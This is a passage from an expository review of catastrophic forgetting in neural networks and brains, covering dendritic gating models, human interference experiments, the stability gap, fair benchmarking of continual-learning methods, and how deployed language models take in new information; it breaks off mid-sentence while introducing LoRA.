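Abhiram Iyer and colleagues (2022) placed the gate inside each unit, in a model they call active dendrites. Besides its normal input, a unit has several dendritic segments, each with its own weights $u_j$, that receive a list of numbers $c$ describing the context. The segment that responds most strongly scales the unit's activity $y$:

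$$\hat{y} = y\,\sigma\!\left(\max_j\, u_j \cdot c\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A winner-take-all step then keeps only the most active units. Through training, different contexts come to select different groups of units, whereas Masse and colleagues chose the groups at random.

For the scrambled digits, the context was the average image of each task. During testing, the network received no label and chose the stored average closest to the new image. That works well here because each scramble moves the ink to different pixels, so the averages are quite different. It would work much less well for tasks with similar inputs, and it could not help if the same image needed different answers at different times.

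In Iyer and colleagues' model, a context still switches whole units up or down. More radically, one neuron might take part in several memories through different dendritic branches. Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan reported in 2015 that different motor tasks triggered activity and strengthened synapses on separate branches of the same neurons in mice. But it is uncertain how independent the branches are. Palmer and colleagues found in 2014 that most local dendritic spikes during sensory stimulation came with a spike in the cell body.

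Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues modeled this idea in detail in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Neuron, August 2026). Their model concerns assemblies, groups of strongly connected neurons that become active together and may each represent one concept. Every excitatory neuron in the model has several branches, and inhibitory neurons normally keep the synapses on those branches from changing. A context lifts the inhibition from particular branches, and learning can take place only on those. This is a form of partial freezing in which each branch freezes as a unit.

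Miehl (2025) describes a network of 400 such neurons that formed stable assemblies on whichever branches a context had opened. Assemblies could share neurons without erasing each other. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the Munich research cluster involved, adds that part of the original input was enough to recall an assembly. The model could also link assemblies in different brain areas without losing earlier ones. In one task, a downstream area distinguished two visually identical sights by combining them with sounds.

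The number of branches presumably limits how well this can protect earlier learning. If each context opened one of a neuron's five branches at random, two contexts would open the same branch a fifth of the time, and their memories could interfere there. The model also assumes that inhibitory neurons already signal the right context, and doesn't explain how a brain would learn to produce that signal.

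The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation. In the spine experiments, two motor skills shared more neurons than synapses, which is encouraging, but the experiments did not test whether inhibition keeps the skills apart. However, *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories* found that memories formed close together in time tend to share dendrites, which seems to link them. A mechanism that always gave new learning its own branches would lose that benefit.

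### Which methods have to be told the task?

Lässig and colleagues tried to avoid using outside information altogether. Their network uses feedback from its output error to adjust the activity of its hidden units during training, then silences all but the most active. Only the incoming weights of these active units change. Extra connections within each layer learn which units should not fire together, so that inputs of the same kind keep activating the same group. On Split MNIST, sparse activity and the extra connections reduced forgetting only when combined.

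It performed about as well as EWC and synaptic intelligence without being told where one task ended and the next began. In the class-incremental setting, matching them is a modest result, because both methods scored close to plain training in other groups' experiments. The table compares what each method receives from outside in the tests described here.

| Method | During training | During testing |
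|---|---|---|
| EWC, synaptic intelligence | When each task ends | Depends on the test |
| EWC on Atari | Infers the game | Infers the game |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control | When each task ends | Nothing in class-incremental tests |
| Benna–Fusi synapses | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random gating with stabilisation | Which task it is | Which task it is |
| Active dendrites, scrambled digits | Which task it is | Infers the task from the image |
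| Lässig and colleagues' network | Nothing | Nothing |

The dendritic inhibition model is hard to place in such a table because its context signal represents information that another part of the brain would have to work out. Gating methods score highest in this group, but they are also given the most information about the task. A fair comparison would have to give every method the same information, or count the errors a gated network makes when it has to identify the task itself.

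## Do brains themselves avoid catastrophic forgetting?

People sometimes forget things because they have learned something new. Psychologists call this retroactive interference. The Donders Institute's *The more we learn, the more we forget?* describes an everyday case, in which learning a word in one language makes its equivalent in another harder to recall, even though the brain has not run out of space. Yet research on continual learning usually starts from the premise that brains have solved this problem. A typical example is the headline of The Transmitter's article on dendritic inhibition, "How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'".

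### What word lists showed

In 1931, John McGeoch and William McDonald asked people to learn a list of adjectives perfectly, spend ten minutes resting or learning something else, and then recall the list. On average, people recalled 4.5 words after resting, 3.7 after learning numbers, 2.2 after learning unrelated adjectives, and 1.3 after learning synonyms of the original words. Recall was about 70% lower after synonyms than after rest, so it can drop sharply when new material is similar enough to the old.

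Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood ran a harsher test in 1959. People learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. After 20 rounds on the second list, they could still recall about half of the first. They were allowed to give both adjectives for each syllable, so competition from the new answers doesn't fully explain why they forgot the old ones. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this experiment, it lost the first list completely. People experience the same kind of interference, but usually less of it.

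Repeated practice narrows the difference. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that learned ten tasks and practised the old ones each time a new one was added. It forgot more slowly as it relearned more tasks, as the researchers had expected from studies of human memory.

### When people and networks need opposite schedules

The best-known evidence that people learn differently comes from a 2018 study by Timo Flesch and colleagues. Participants saw pictures of trees with varying amounts of leaves and branches, and decided whether to plant each one. In one garden only the leaves determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only the branches did. They had to discover both rules by trial and error. Some practised one garden for hundreds of trials before moving to the other (blocked training), while others switched between gardens from trial to trial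 (interleaved training).

Everyone then took the same test, which mixed the two gardens and gave no feedback. The blocked group did better, even though it had switched gardens only once in training. Deep networks showed the reverse pattern, doing extremely well after interleaved training and forgetting the first garden after blocked training. According to Flesch and colleagues, blocked practice helped people keep the two rules apart, but did not sharpen their judgement of leaves and branches or reduce their careless errors.

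A later model, *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023), offers an explanation. Its network receives a signal for the current garden, but part of that signal carries over from earlier trials. If 90% carries over, the signal late in a long block points almost entirely to the right garden, so the network can learn to link each garden to its own units. When the gardens alternate, only about 53% of the signal does, and the two sets of units never separate properly.

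People do not always learn better in blocks. Flesch and colleagues cite studies in which varied practice helped people learn sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and the styles of painters. People and networks can also benefit from the same schedule. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that both tend to settle on rules that are too simple for the data, and that both improve if they learn simple rules before exceptions. The garden experiment is good evidence that people can learn on a schedule that makes an ordinary network fail, but it involved only two rules, so it is weak evidence of how people would manage a long series.

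### When people and networks fail alike

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, paired each of 305 people with a small network that received the same examples in the same order. Both learned where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Every plant's winter position was at the same angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, with no announcement that the task had changed. Their winter angle was the same as before, 30° different or 180° different, depending on the group. After another 120 trials, the first plants returned, this time without feedback on their winter positions.

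After a 30° change, the networks had completely lost the old rule and applied the new angle to the old plants. After a 180° change, they went back to the old rule without any interference. Hidden-layer activity explains the difference. When the two rules were similar, a network reused the same patterns of activity, so it learned the second rule quickly but overwrote the first. When the rules were opposite, it formed a separate set of patterns, which took longer but left the first rule intact.

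Like the networks, people learned a new rule more easily when it was similar to the old one, and they were then more likely to apply it to the old plants. But the effect was much smaller in people. Their probability of using the new rule in the retest was about 0.2 higher after a 30° change than after a 180° change, whereas the networks' probability went from 0 to 1. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference in both people and networks when two tasks were similar but not identical.

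The human average combines two very different groups. Of the 80 people who learned both rules in the 30° condition, 38 used the new rule on the old plants and 42 returned to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, after a remark by Charles Darwin about taxonomists. The table compares both groups with two kinds of network. Accuracy is 1 for a perfect answer and averages 0.5 for guessing.

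| | Lumpers | Splitters | "Rich" networks | "Lazy" networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the new plants appear | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter position they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Memory for individual summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Splitters were better than lumpers at remembering individual plants, and they remembered more accurately in which half of the experiment they had first seen each plant (90% against 76%). Lumpers were better at applying a rule to new cases, so they did not forget more just because they were paying less attention.

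The two kinds of network differ only in the size of their starting weights. With small starting weights, a network reshapes its hidden layer to fit the task ("rich" learning). With large ones, the hidden layer stays close to its random starting weights and most of the learning happens in the output weights ("lazy" learning). In the retest, rich networks always used the new rule, while lazy networks used it with a probability of 0.20. Networks with elastic weight consolidation, replay or separate modules matched the splitters less well than lazy networks did.

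Lazy learning resembles learning in the mushroom body, where a largely random layer stays fixed and the output synapses change. If the comparison holds, a fly should behave like a splitter, with little interference between lessons but also little transfer.

People who used the new rule on the old plants had not necessarily forgotten the old rule. Nobody had told them whether the change of angle applied to all plants, and without feedback the latest rule was a reasonable guess. Measuring how quickly they relearned the old rule would have helped to settle this, as it did for Hetherington and Seidenberg's network. The experiment also took about 35 minutes, too short for the slow transfer from hippocampus to cortex that McClelland and colleagues describe.

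### The stability gap

Networks can also lose an old skill for a short time while they are still practising it. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. Even with replay, they found a stability gap, which is a temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when a new task begins, followed by at least partial recovery.

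The gap grows as tasks become less alike. In a series of tasks with rotated digits, the lowest accuracy on old tasks fell from 94.3% to 69.2% as the rotation between tasks increased. The usual measures mostly don't capture this. Increasing the rotation from 60° to 80° raised final forgetting by only 1.1 points, but made the steepest short-term drop 5 points worse.

The two-input unit also has a stability gap. Learning task A (output 1 for the input (1, 1)) leaves its weights at (0.5, 0.5). Suppose it then trains on both A and task B (output 0 for (1, 0)) at every step. At first A has no error, so only B changes the weights. B lowers $w_1$, which also lowers the output for A. A then has an error, which raises $w_2$. With small steps, the output for A falls to about 0.86 before returning to 1, and the weights end at (0, 1).

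None of this loss is necessary. Along the straight line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), the two weights add up to 1, so the output for A never changes. In *Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (2026), van de Ven describes the same situation in larger networks, where there is a straight path without forgetting but gradient steps do not follow it.

More replay is therefore not enough to remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) found the gap even when a network kept training on all the old data alongside the new. *Chunking* (2023) also found it when each new portion of data came from the same distribution as the last. Changing how the network moves from one task to the next is more promising. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reduces the gap by gradually raising the influence of new examples from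 zero. In the two-input unit, a slow enough increase would keep the output for A close to 1.

Researchers at the University of Groningen and KU Leuven searched the literature for evidence that people have a stability gap, meaning that they briefly lose a skill they are still practising. They published their work in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in November 2026. They hope that this kind of forgetting will help explain how the human brain learns, according to the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026). If people do have a stability gap, their brains might be learning in small error-reducing steps, much as networks do; otherwise, the brain would need some other way to take in new material.

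In a talk in March 2026, van de Ven still treated the question as open and outlined an experiment. People would first learn one task well, then train on that task and a new one together, while being tested on the first task throughout. If there were a stability gap, their performance on the first task would drop soon after the new task began and recover later.

The experiment would need to control for task switching, because people become slower and less accurate whenever they switch tasks. Their performance could therefore dip without any forgetting. One option is a second group that mixes the first task with another task it already knows, which involves just as much switching but little new learning. Frequent tests could also hide a gap by giving people extra practice.

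Northwestern University's *Forgetting may be a crucial step to remembering later* (2024) reports temporary memory lapses in people after training. These lapses seem to be part of how a memory forms, not disruption by a new task. A University of Groningen doctoral project on temporary forgetting in networks and people runs until 2029.

### Interference in insects

Flies also show retroactive interference, and the Rac1 experiments suggest that some of it is active forgetting. In honeybees, old memories can survive even when the bees behave as if they had forgotten. Ken Cheng and Antone Wignall (2006) trained free-flying bees to find food beside one landmark and then beside another. If the food was to the right of the first landmark and to the left of the second, the bees did much worse when tested on the first again. The loss was small or absent when the two tasks did not require conflicting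 responses. Cheng and Wignall concluded that the new memory competes with the old one but does not erase it.

Bumblebees can also mix up their memories. Kathryn Hunt and Lars Chittka (2015) trained them on a black-and-white pattern and then on a plain colour. When tested one or three days later, the bees came to prefer a flower that combined the pattern with the colour, although they had never seen one.

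Interference probably matters outside the laboratory too. In 1986, Alcinda Lewis found that cabbage white butterflies became worse at extracting nectar from one kind of flower after learning to extract it from a second. This may be one reason many insects keep visiting the same kind of flower.

These experiments barely test how much an insect can remember. A fly in the laboratory usually learns only one or two associations before its test, while the FlyModel had to learn up to 100 classes. The simple model of the mushroom body predicts that flies will start to avoid harmless odours after about 50 others have been paired with punishment, but testing this would require much longer training than flies normally get. Until someone does this, the fly's circuit is a plausible source of ideas for continual learning, but not a proven way to learn a long series of tasks.

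### What animals retain, and what they start with

Larger animals have had harder tests. In 2006, Joël Fagot and Robert Cook reported that pigeons could memorise the correct responses to 800 to 1,200 pictures before reaching a limit. Baboons learned at least 3,500 and were still improving after three years.

Lionel Standing (1973) showed people 10,000 pictures, each for a few seconds. Two days later, they picked the familiar picture from a pair 83% of the time, which implies that they recognised about 6,600 of them. This is much easier than choosing among thousands of labels, but a network trained in the ordinary way does far worse even on Split MNIST, which has only five tasks.

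Human memories can also last through decades of other learning. Harry Bahrick (1984) tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then hardly changed for up to 30 years, although most had rarely used the language. Pisupati and Niv, in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, call the ability to accumulate knowledge over a lifetime astounding, but they also think researchers can learn from the failures of both brains and machines. Brains clearly forget less than networks trained in the standard way, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because people keep returning to old tasks in everyday life and most benchmarks never repeat them.

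Animals also don't start from random weights. A newly hatched fly already has working odour receptors, inborn reactions to some smells and dopamine neurons that respond to sugar and shock. Most of this stays in place while the fly learns, much as a pretrained backbone does. A network with a pretrained backbone is therefore a fairer comparison for an adult animal than one trained from scratch.

A good starting state seems to reduce forgetting. In the 2018 garden experiment, networks forgot less under blocked training if they had first learned to model the tree pictures without labels. Blocked training also helped people most if they already tended to see the trees in terms of leaves and branches. Pretrained robot-control models also forgot surprisingly little on the LIBERO tasks.

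But evolution cannot hand down knowledge the way pretraining does, which gives a network an exact starting value for every weight. Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it has to specify rules for wiring one. The human genome holds about six billion bits, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, so there is less than one bit for each synapse.

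Evolution also selects animals partly for how well they keep learning, whereas ordinary pretraining does not optimise networks for this. ANML is a closer counterpart to evolution because it was trained on whole sequences of tasks until its gate helped it retain them. When an animal resists forgetting better than a network, the cause could therefore be its inherited features, its inherited learning rules or both. Comparing the animal with a network that starts from random weights cannot separate these explanations.

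## Do brain-inspired methods beat simple ones in fair tests?

A brain-inspired method with better features, more storage or more training than the method it is compared with may score higher for those reasons rather than because of the mechanism it borrowed from a brain. Comparisons between animals and networks have the same problem.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives every method the same features, memory, computation and information about the task, and tunes them all equally well. It also includes a simple control and an ablation that removes only the part borrowed from biology. A test that breaks any of these conditions can show a gain that the borrowed part did not produce.

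Pretrained features alone can determine which method scores higher. Janson and colleagues froze a pretrained transformer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. This scored 88.53% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, better than most of the leading methods that started from the same transformer. A new method that scored 85% with this transformer would look like a large advance over networks trained from scratch, even though it scored lower than this simple averaging method.

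Memory use is easy to miscount because a method that stores no old images may store something larger, such as an image generator. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) lists a generative replay method that reached 15.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 34.5-megabyte generator. Ordinary replay reached 41.3% with 1,000 stored images, which took up about 3 megabytes.

Replay also adds computation, so some of its benefit could come from longer training. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) corrects for this by replacing some of the new data with old data. If plain training uses 100 billion new tokens (words or pieces of words), the version with 5% replay uses 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

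Information about the task can raise a method's score more than any mechanism for preventing forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, scores almost 80 points higher on Split MNIST when it receives the task label.

Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026), which tests robots that learn how well they can drive over different terrain, avoids this by choosing every method's settings with the same rule, which gives equal weight to adapting to new terrain and remembering old terrain. A comparison would also be misleading if only some methods used data augmentation, an ordinary technique that trains a network on altered copies of its images. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022)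 found that it significantly improved many methods.

The control and the ablation show where a gain comes from. Most of Fly-CL's speed comes from a statistical shortcut, but without these tests a reader might attribute it to the fly-inspired design.

Some researchers think that methods differ too much for test conditions to be equalised. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) instead lists what each method requires. Its own learner makes 1,000 updates, one per image, while the baselines make 4,000. Replay reached an accuracy of about 0.93 when it could store enough images, but the paper treats those settings as no longer comparable. That is reasonable for a device that cannot store images, though the result is still relevant for one that can.

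### A method that starts again every time

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania designed GDumb as a deliberately simple competitor. It works as follows:

1. Keep a buffer with room for a fixed number of examples.
2. Give each class an equal share. When the buffer is full, an example of an underrepresented class replaces a random one from the largest class.
3. When someone needs predictions, train a new network from scratch on the buffer alone.
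4. If the test reveals the task, ignore the outputs for all other classes.

GDumb trains a new network for each test, using only the examples it has stored, so the network cannot forget earlier training but also learns nothing from discarded examples. If another method stores as many examples and still scores lower, it has gained nothing, on balance, from seeing the rest of the stream.

The table gives final accuracies in some of the tests. "One pass" means that a learner sees each image once unless it stores it.

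| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blurred task boundaries | 500 | 45.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one pass, task known | 1,105 | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1% | 46.9% |

GDumb won most of its comparisons, including several against methods designed for the test being used, but it lost clearly on CIFAR-100 in these two settings. With 2,000 images for 100 classes, it had only 20 images per class to train on. Methods that kept training the same network could still benefit from images they no longer stored.

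The simple method GDumb was compared with replay through feedback, the forerunner of brain-inspired replay. On MNIST, with a budget of 4,400 images, GDumb scored 97.8% and replay through feedback 92.6%. When the task was given at test time, GDumb scored 99.8% and replay through feedback 99.7%.

GDumb's own comparisons are not perfectly fair either. It used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, on every dataset except MNIST, so CutMix may explain some of its lead on CIFAR-10 but not its four-point lead on MNIST.

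Computation is a more serious problem, because GDumb needs a new training run for every update. One run took 60 seconds, compared with 250 for EWC and 5,238 for gradient episodic memory, even though GDumb ran on a slower graphics card. But a system that had to be ready after each of 20 tasks could need up to 20 minutes. In a later paper, Prabhu and other colleagues call GDumb "degenerate but well-performing", and blame research that sets no firm limit on computation.

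### What happens when computation is equal

In that later paper, *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues let every method store all the old data but limited how much it could train at each stage. They argue that this is closer to what companies face. Storing one recent benchmark costs at most six cents a month, while a single training run on it costs about $100.

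The control keeps training one network on samples from all the data stored so far, with equal numbers from each class. Methods that need extra computation at each step get fewer steps. Distillation, which also trains the network to reproduce an earlier version's outputs, gets two thirds as many, and methods that search for the most useful old examples get half.

No method consistently beat the control. In one test, the learner already had the data for 1,000 ImageNet classes and received another 1,000 classes in stages. The control averaged 64.9%, and one of the best distillation methods averaged 64.0%. On photographs of landmarks, which arrived in the order people had uploaded them, the control scored 35.7% and the distillation method 26.4%. The control finished the landmark test 11.4 points ahead with 40 training steps per stage, but only 3.9 points ahead with 400, so distillation seems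 to need a lot of computation to be worthwhile.

These results provide little evidence about methods that are meant to work without old data, such as the FlyModel or the sleep algorithm. The comparison included neither, and because it allowed unlimited storage, their low storage use would not have counted in their favor.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues tested one idea that resembles the fly's design, training only the output layer. Each step then takes less computation, so they allowed three times as many steps. Output-only training ended 23.7 points below full training with an ordinary pretrained network, but only 9.5 points below it with a stronger one. Output-only training of the stronger network also beat full training of the ordinary one by 8.1 points on average. Training only the output layer can therefore be a sensible way to save computation if the network's features are good.

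Balaji, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Effectiveness of Memory Replay in Large Scale Continual Learning* that plain replay was also effective on large-scale tasks other than classification, though it did worse with a small memory. They proposed replaying compressed middle-layer activity along with the stored examples, an idea similar to internal replay.

### The newest comparisons

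Standard tests may still overstate how well many methods work. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 19 methods into one software framework and removed three common advantages: repeated passes through the data, uncounted memory, and tasks made up of related classes. Many methods then did significantly worse. FlyGCL had the third advantage in its simulated odour test.

None of the 19 methods tests the fly's circuit, so the best evidence comes from the papers on brain-inspired methods. The next table compares three methods from 2026, and one replay system, with the strongest ordinary method of reasonably similar purpose in the same experiments.

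| Brain-inspired method | Ordinary method | Brain-inspired score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly-CL, bird species | RanPAC | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Replay modelled on local sleep, Split MNIST | DER++ | 91.6% | 91.5% |
| FlyGCL, robot tasks with spatial relations | Replay of 10% of old data | 83.1% | 71.5% |
| FlyGCL, robot tasks with objects | Replay of 10% of old data | 86.1% | 89.5% |
| Equilibrium Fisher Control, CIFAR-10 | DER++ with 200 images | 50.2% | 62.3% |

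FlyGCL and Equilibrium Fisher Control store no old examples. This makes FlyGCL's lead on spatial relations the most impressive result here and probably explains part of Equilibrium Fisher Control's loss to DER++. On this evidence, brain-inspired methods have no general advantage in accuracy, but they are competitive and can be the better choice when storing data is impossible.

### Are the benchmarks too small and artificial?

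Most of these tests divide a collection of small images into tasks, and a method's rank can depend on how the images are divided. When CIFAR-100 was split into 20 tasks, GDumb's accuracy averaged 45.2% over the stages, while BiC, a method that corrects the output layer's bias towards new classes, averaged 63.8%. When the learner instead started with 50 classes and then received the rest one at a time, GDumb scored 58.4% and BiC 47.1%. A small lead in one version of the test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

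Several brain-inspired results go beyond image classes. EWC and the active-forgetting method CAF learned series of Atari games, Spi-Fly learned real odour data, and DeltaHippo helped a language model learn to classify relations between people, places and organisations. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) tests a network with local learning rules on text from a series of domains. It compares the network with a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that has the same number of parameters (about 6.5 million). This controls well for size, but the Transformer learns either with no protection against forgetting or with a version of EWC. The comparison omits replay, the obvious strong competitor.

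FlyGCL covers the widest range, with robots, language and video. But a more realistic benchmark can be a poor test of forgetting. On the video benchmark Ego-Exo, *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* reports a final accuracy of 58.1% for plain sequential training, 59.4% for replay and 58.0% for EWC, with standard deviations between 6 and 9 points. With plain training, accuracy on old tasks even rose slightly on average, so there was hardly any forgetting to prevent.

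Small benchmarks need little enough compute to allow thorough ablations, and they are useful for rejecting methods. But a method that does well on them may not do well on harder ones, as Equilibrium Fisher Control's much weaker results on Tiny ImageNet suggest.

### Is the biology added afterwards?

Another objection is that researchers give known techniques biological names. Murray makes a broader version of this argument in *The promise of NeuroAI*, saying that progress mostly happens when engineers solve hard problems and neuroscientists use the solutions afterwards.

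A 2026 network by Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze, in *The Neural Division of Labor*, shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. The network gives each class its own group of hidden units, called an expert. It trains them with a "push-pull" loss inspired by inhibition in the insect smell system. If $a_k$ is the total activity in expert $k$ and $c$ is the correct class, the loss for one image is

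$$L = \log \sum_k a_k - \log a_c = -\log \frac{a_c}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_k$ is the output for class $k$. The two are the same formula with $a_k$ in place of $e^{z_k}$. Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. The real difference is that their loss acts on activity throughout the hidden layers, which encourages the wrong experts to stay silent.

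The loss has two proposed biological interpretations. It resembles the pruning of synapses during early development when the network's experts are separate, and REM sleep when they remain connected. Because the same formula fits two such different processes, it probably has little basis in either. On MNIST, both versions scored 98.15%, compared with 98.19% for the connected network with cross-entropy.

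Both engineering and neuroscience contributed to the use of replay in machine learning. In 1992, Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay for machines that learn by trial and error, two years before Wilson and McNaughton reported replay in sleeping rats. The theory of complementary learning systems later explained why replay should prevent forgetting, and Prabhu, Torr and Dokania credit work on that theory with inspiring the common practice of storing examples from old tasks.

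Shen and colleagues derived the FlyModel from a fly brain circuit, but someone who knew Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory from 1988 could have reached much the same design without studying flies.

This matters for whether more neuroscience would lead to better AI, but it doesn't affect how well a method works. The most convincing evidence that neuroscience helps would be a biological detail that engineers would not otherwise have chosen and whose removal lowers the score. The replay system modelled on local sleep has a modest example, since silencing recently active units completely worked better than halving their activity. EWC, whose formula comes from probability theory, has no such detail.

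### Can engineers copy a circuit that nobody fully understands?

Copying a circuit is useful only if the copied features serve the engineer's purpose. If Kenyon cells have few inputs only to save energy and space, copying that number would mean copying a limitation. It is harder to decide how to copy dopamine's role, because researchers have not settled whether it acts on the fly's synapses as a gate or as an error signal.

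AI's history suggests that a wrong account of the brain can still be useful. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic devices that are either on or off, and this became the basis of artificial neural networks. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), because nervous systems are not wired that way. Computational neuroscientists in the same article are not troubled by the mismatch and still expect biological strategies to make networks more efficient. This supports borrowing from brains, but it also means that an algorithm's success is weak evidence that the biology behind it is correct.

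NeuroAI is research that connects neuroscience and AI. Its supporters see gaps in our understanding of the brain as a reason to study it more. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues call for investment in basic NeuroAI research to speed up progress in AI. The paper's 27 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning.

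Critics of brain-inspired AI often point out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, Zador and colleagues respond that aircraft designers are not trying to achieve bird-level flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. The Wright brothers also studied birds closely.

This is a good argument for studying what animals can do, but a weaker one for copying how they do it. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that artificial networks can use a much wider range of mathematical operations than biological ones. Fly-CL's use of exact ridge regression is a small example. The article also predicts that computer hardware will advance much faster than neuroscience.

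Claims for NeuroAI are easier to test when they specify mechanisms. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies inadequate learning as one of three basic gaps in current AI. Among other things, it suggests learning at several time scales under the control of neuromodulators such as dopamine. So far, there is little evidence for the fly-inspired version of this idea, since different learning speeds contributed little in FlyGCL's odour test.

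There is also disagreement about how much neuroscience influences AI now. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that the connection exists and is growing. A commentary listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argues that citations may underestimate the influence, because people also carried ideas between the fields. Neither kind of evidence can show whether a borrowed idea improved anything.

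The magazine then interviewed David Sussillo, one of the 27 authors and a computational neuroscientist who has worked at Google Brain and Meta. The caption to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have lessons for AI in the long term.

### Accuracy, speed, energy and ideas for neuroscience

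A fly-like layer improved accuracy most when compared with plain gradient training, but those comparisons had no dense layer of the same width as a control. Gains over strong ordinary methods are much smaller or absent. The evidence for a practical gain in speed is better, but little of that gain comes from the features borrowed from the fly.

Energy use is a more natural place to look for an advantage, because brains run on very little power. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Anthony Zador discusses using spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send, to make AI more energy-efficient. Bazhenov and colleagues report that their method lowers firing rates by up to several orders of magnitude and uses fewer synaptic operations. Their separate experts also needed about 272,000 parameters on MNIST instead of 460,000. How much electricity the lower firing rates save depends on the chip, because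 ordinary processors save little energy when units are silent.

The best-supported benefit of these models is to neuroscience, where they have produced predictions specific enough to test. An algorithm can be useful in this way even if it performs worse than GDumb. For example, Bennett and colleagues' model of the mushroom body required inhibition of its dopamine neurons, and Huang and colleagues' later recordings from flies were consistent with this. Equilibrium Fisher Control makes a testable prediction about neurons in the cortex, and the stability gap has led to a proposed experiment on people.

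## What does this research offer large language models?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, normally cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting while people use them, because their weights stay fixed. Companies may collect feedback, then fine-tune, test and release a new version, but the model does not learn from its users between releases, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed models as largely static. Brain-inspired methods would be useful if they let companies update the weights more often without damaging what the model can already do.

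### How a deployed model gets new information

The quickest way to give a large language model new information is to put it in the context window, the text that the model can read while it answers. This text can include the conversation so far, documents and search results. The model can use a fact or follow an instruction as soon as it appears there, but loses it when the text is removed.

External memory keeps notes outside the model and adds them to the context when needed. In ChatGPT, this began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. Since 2025, a background process has also built up notes from past chats, as OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains. The 2026 version revises notes as time passes, so a note about a planned trip to Singapore is later updated to describe a past trip.

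Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar feature for Claude agents, still in research preview. The feature reads an existing set of notes and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new set with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It leaves the original notes untouched in case the developer prefers them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* adds that the process can find mistakes that recur across sessions. Both companies' features reorganise recent experience offline, as sleep does, but they change notes rather than the model's weights.

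A language model can lose knowledge even when its weights stay fixed. When a conversation outgrows the context window, many coding assistants replace it with a summary, and later summarise that summary. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three such rounds, while training the same knowledge into the weights preserved 80.4%.

The remaining two ways change the weights. One is to continue the original training on newer text, usually with some replay of older text. Outside developers often can't do this because companies tend not to release their training data, as Kumar (2025) points out in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. The other is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning on medical questions lowered Qwen3's score on school maths by 32.5 points.

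A popular compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

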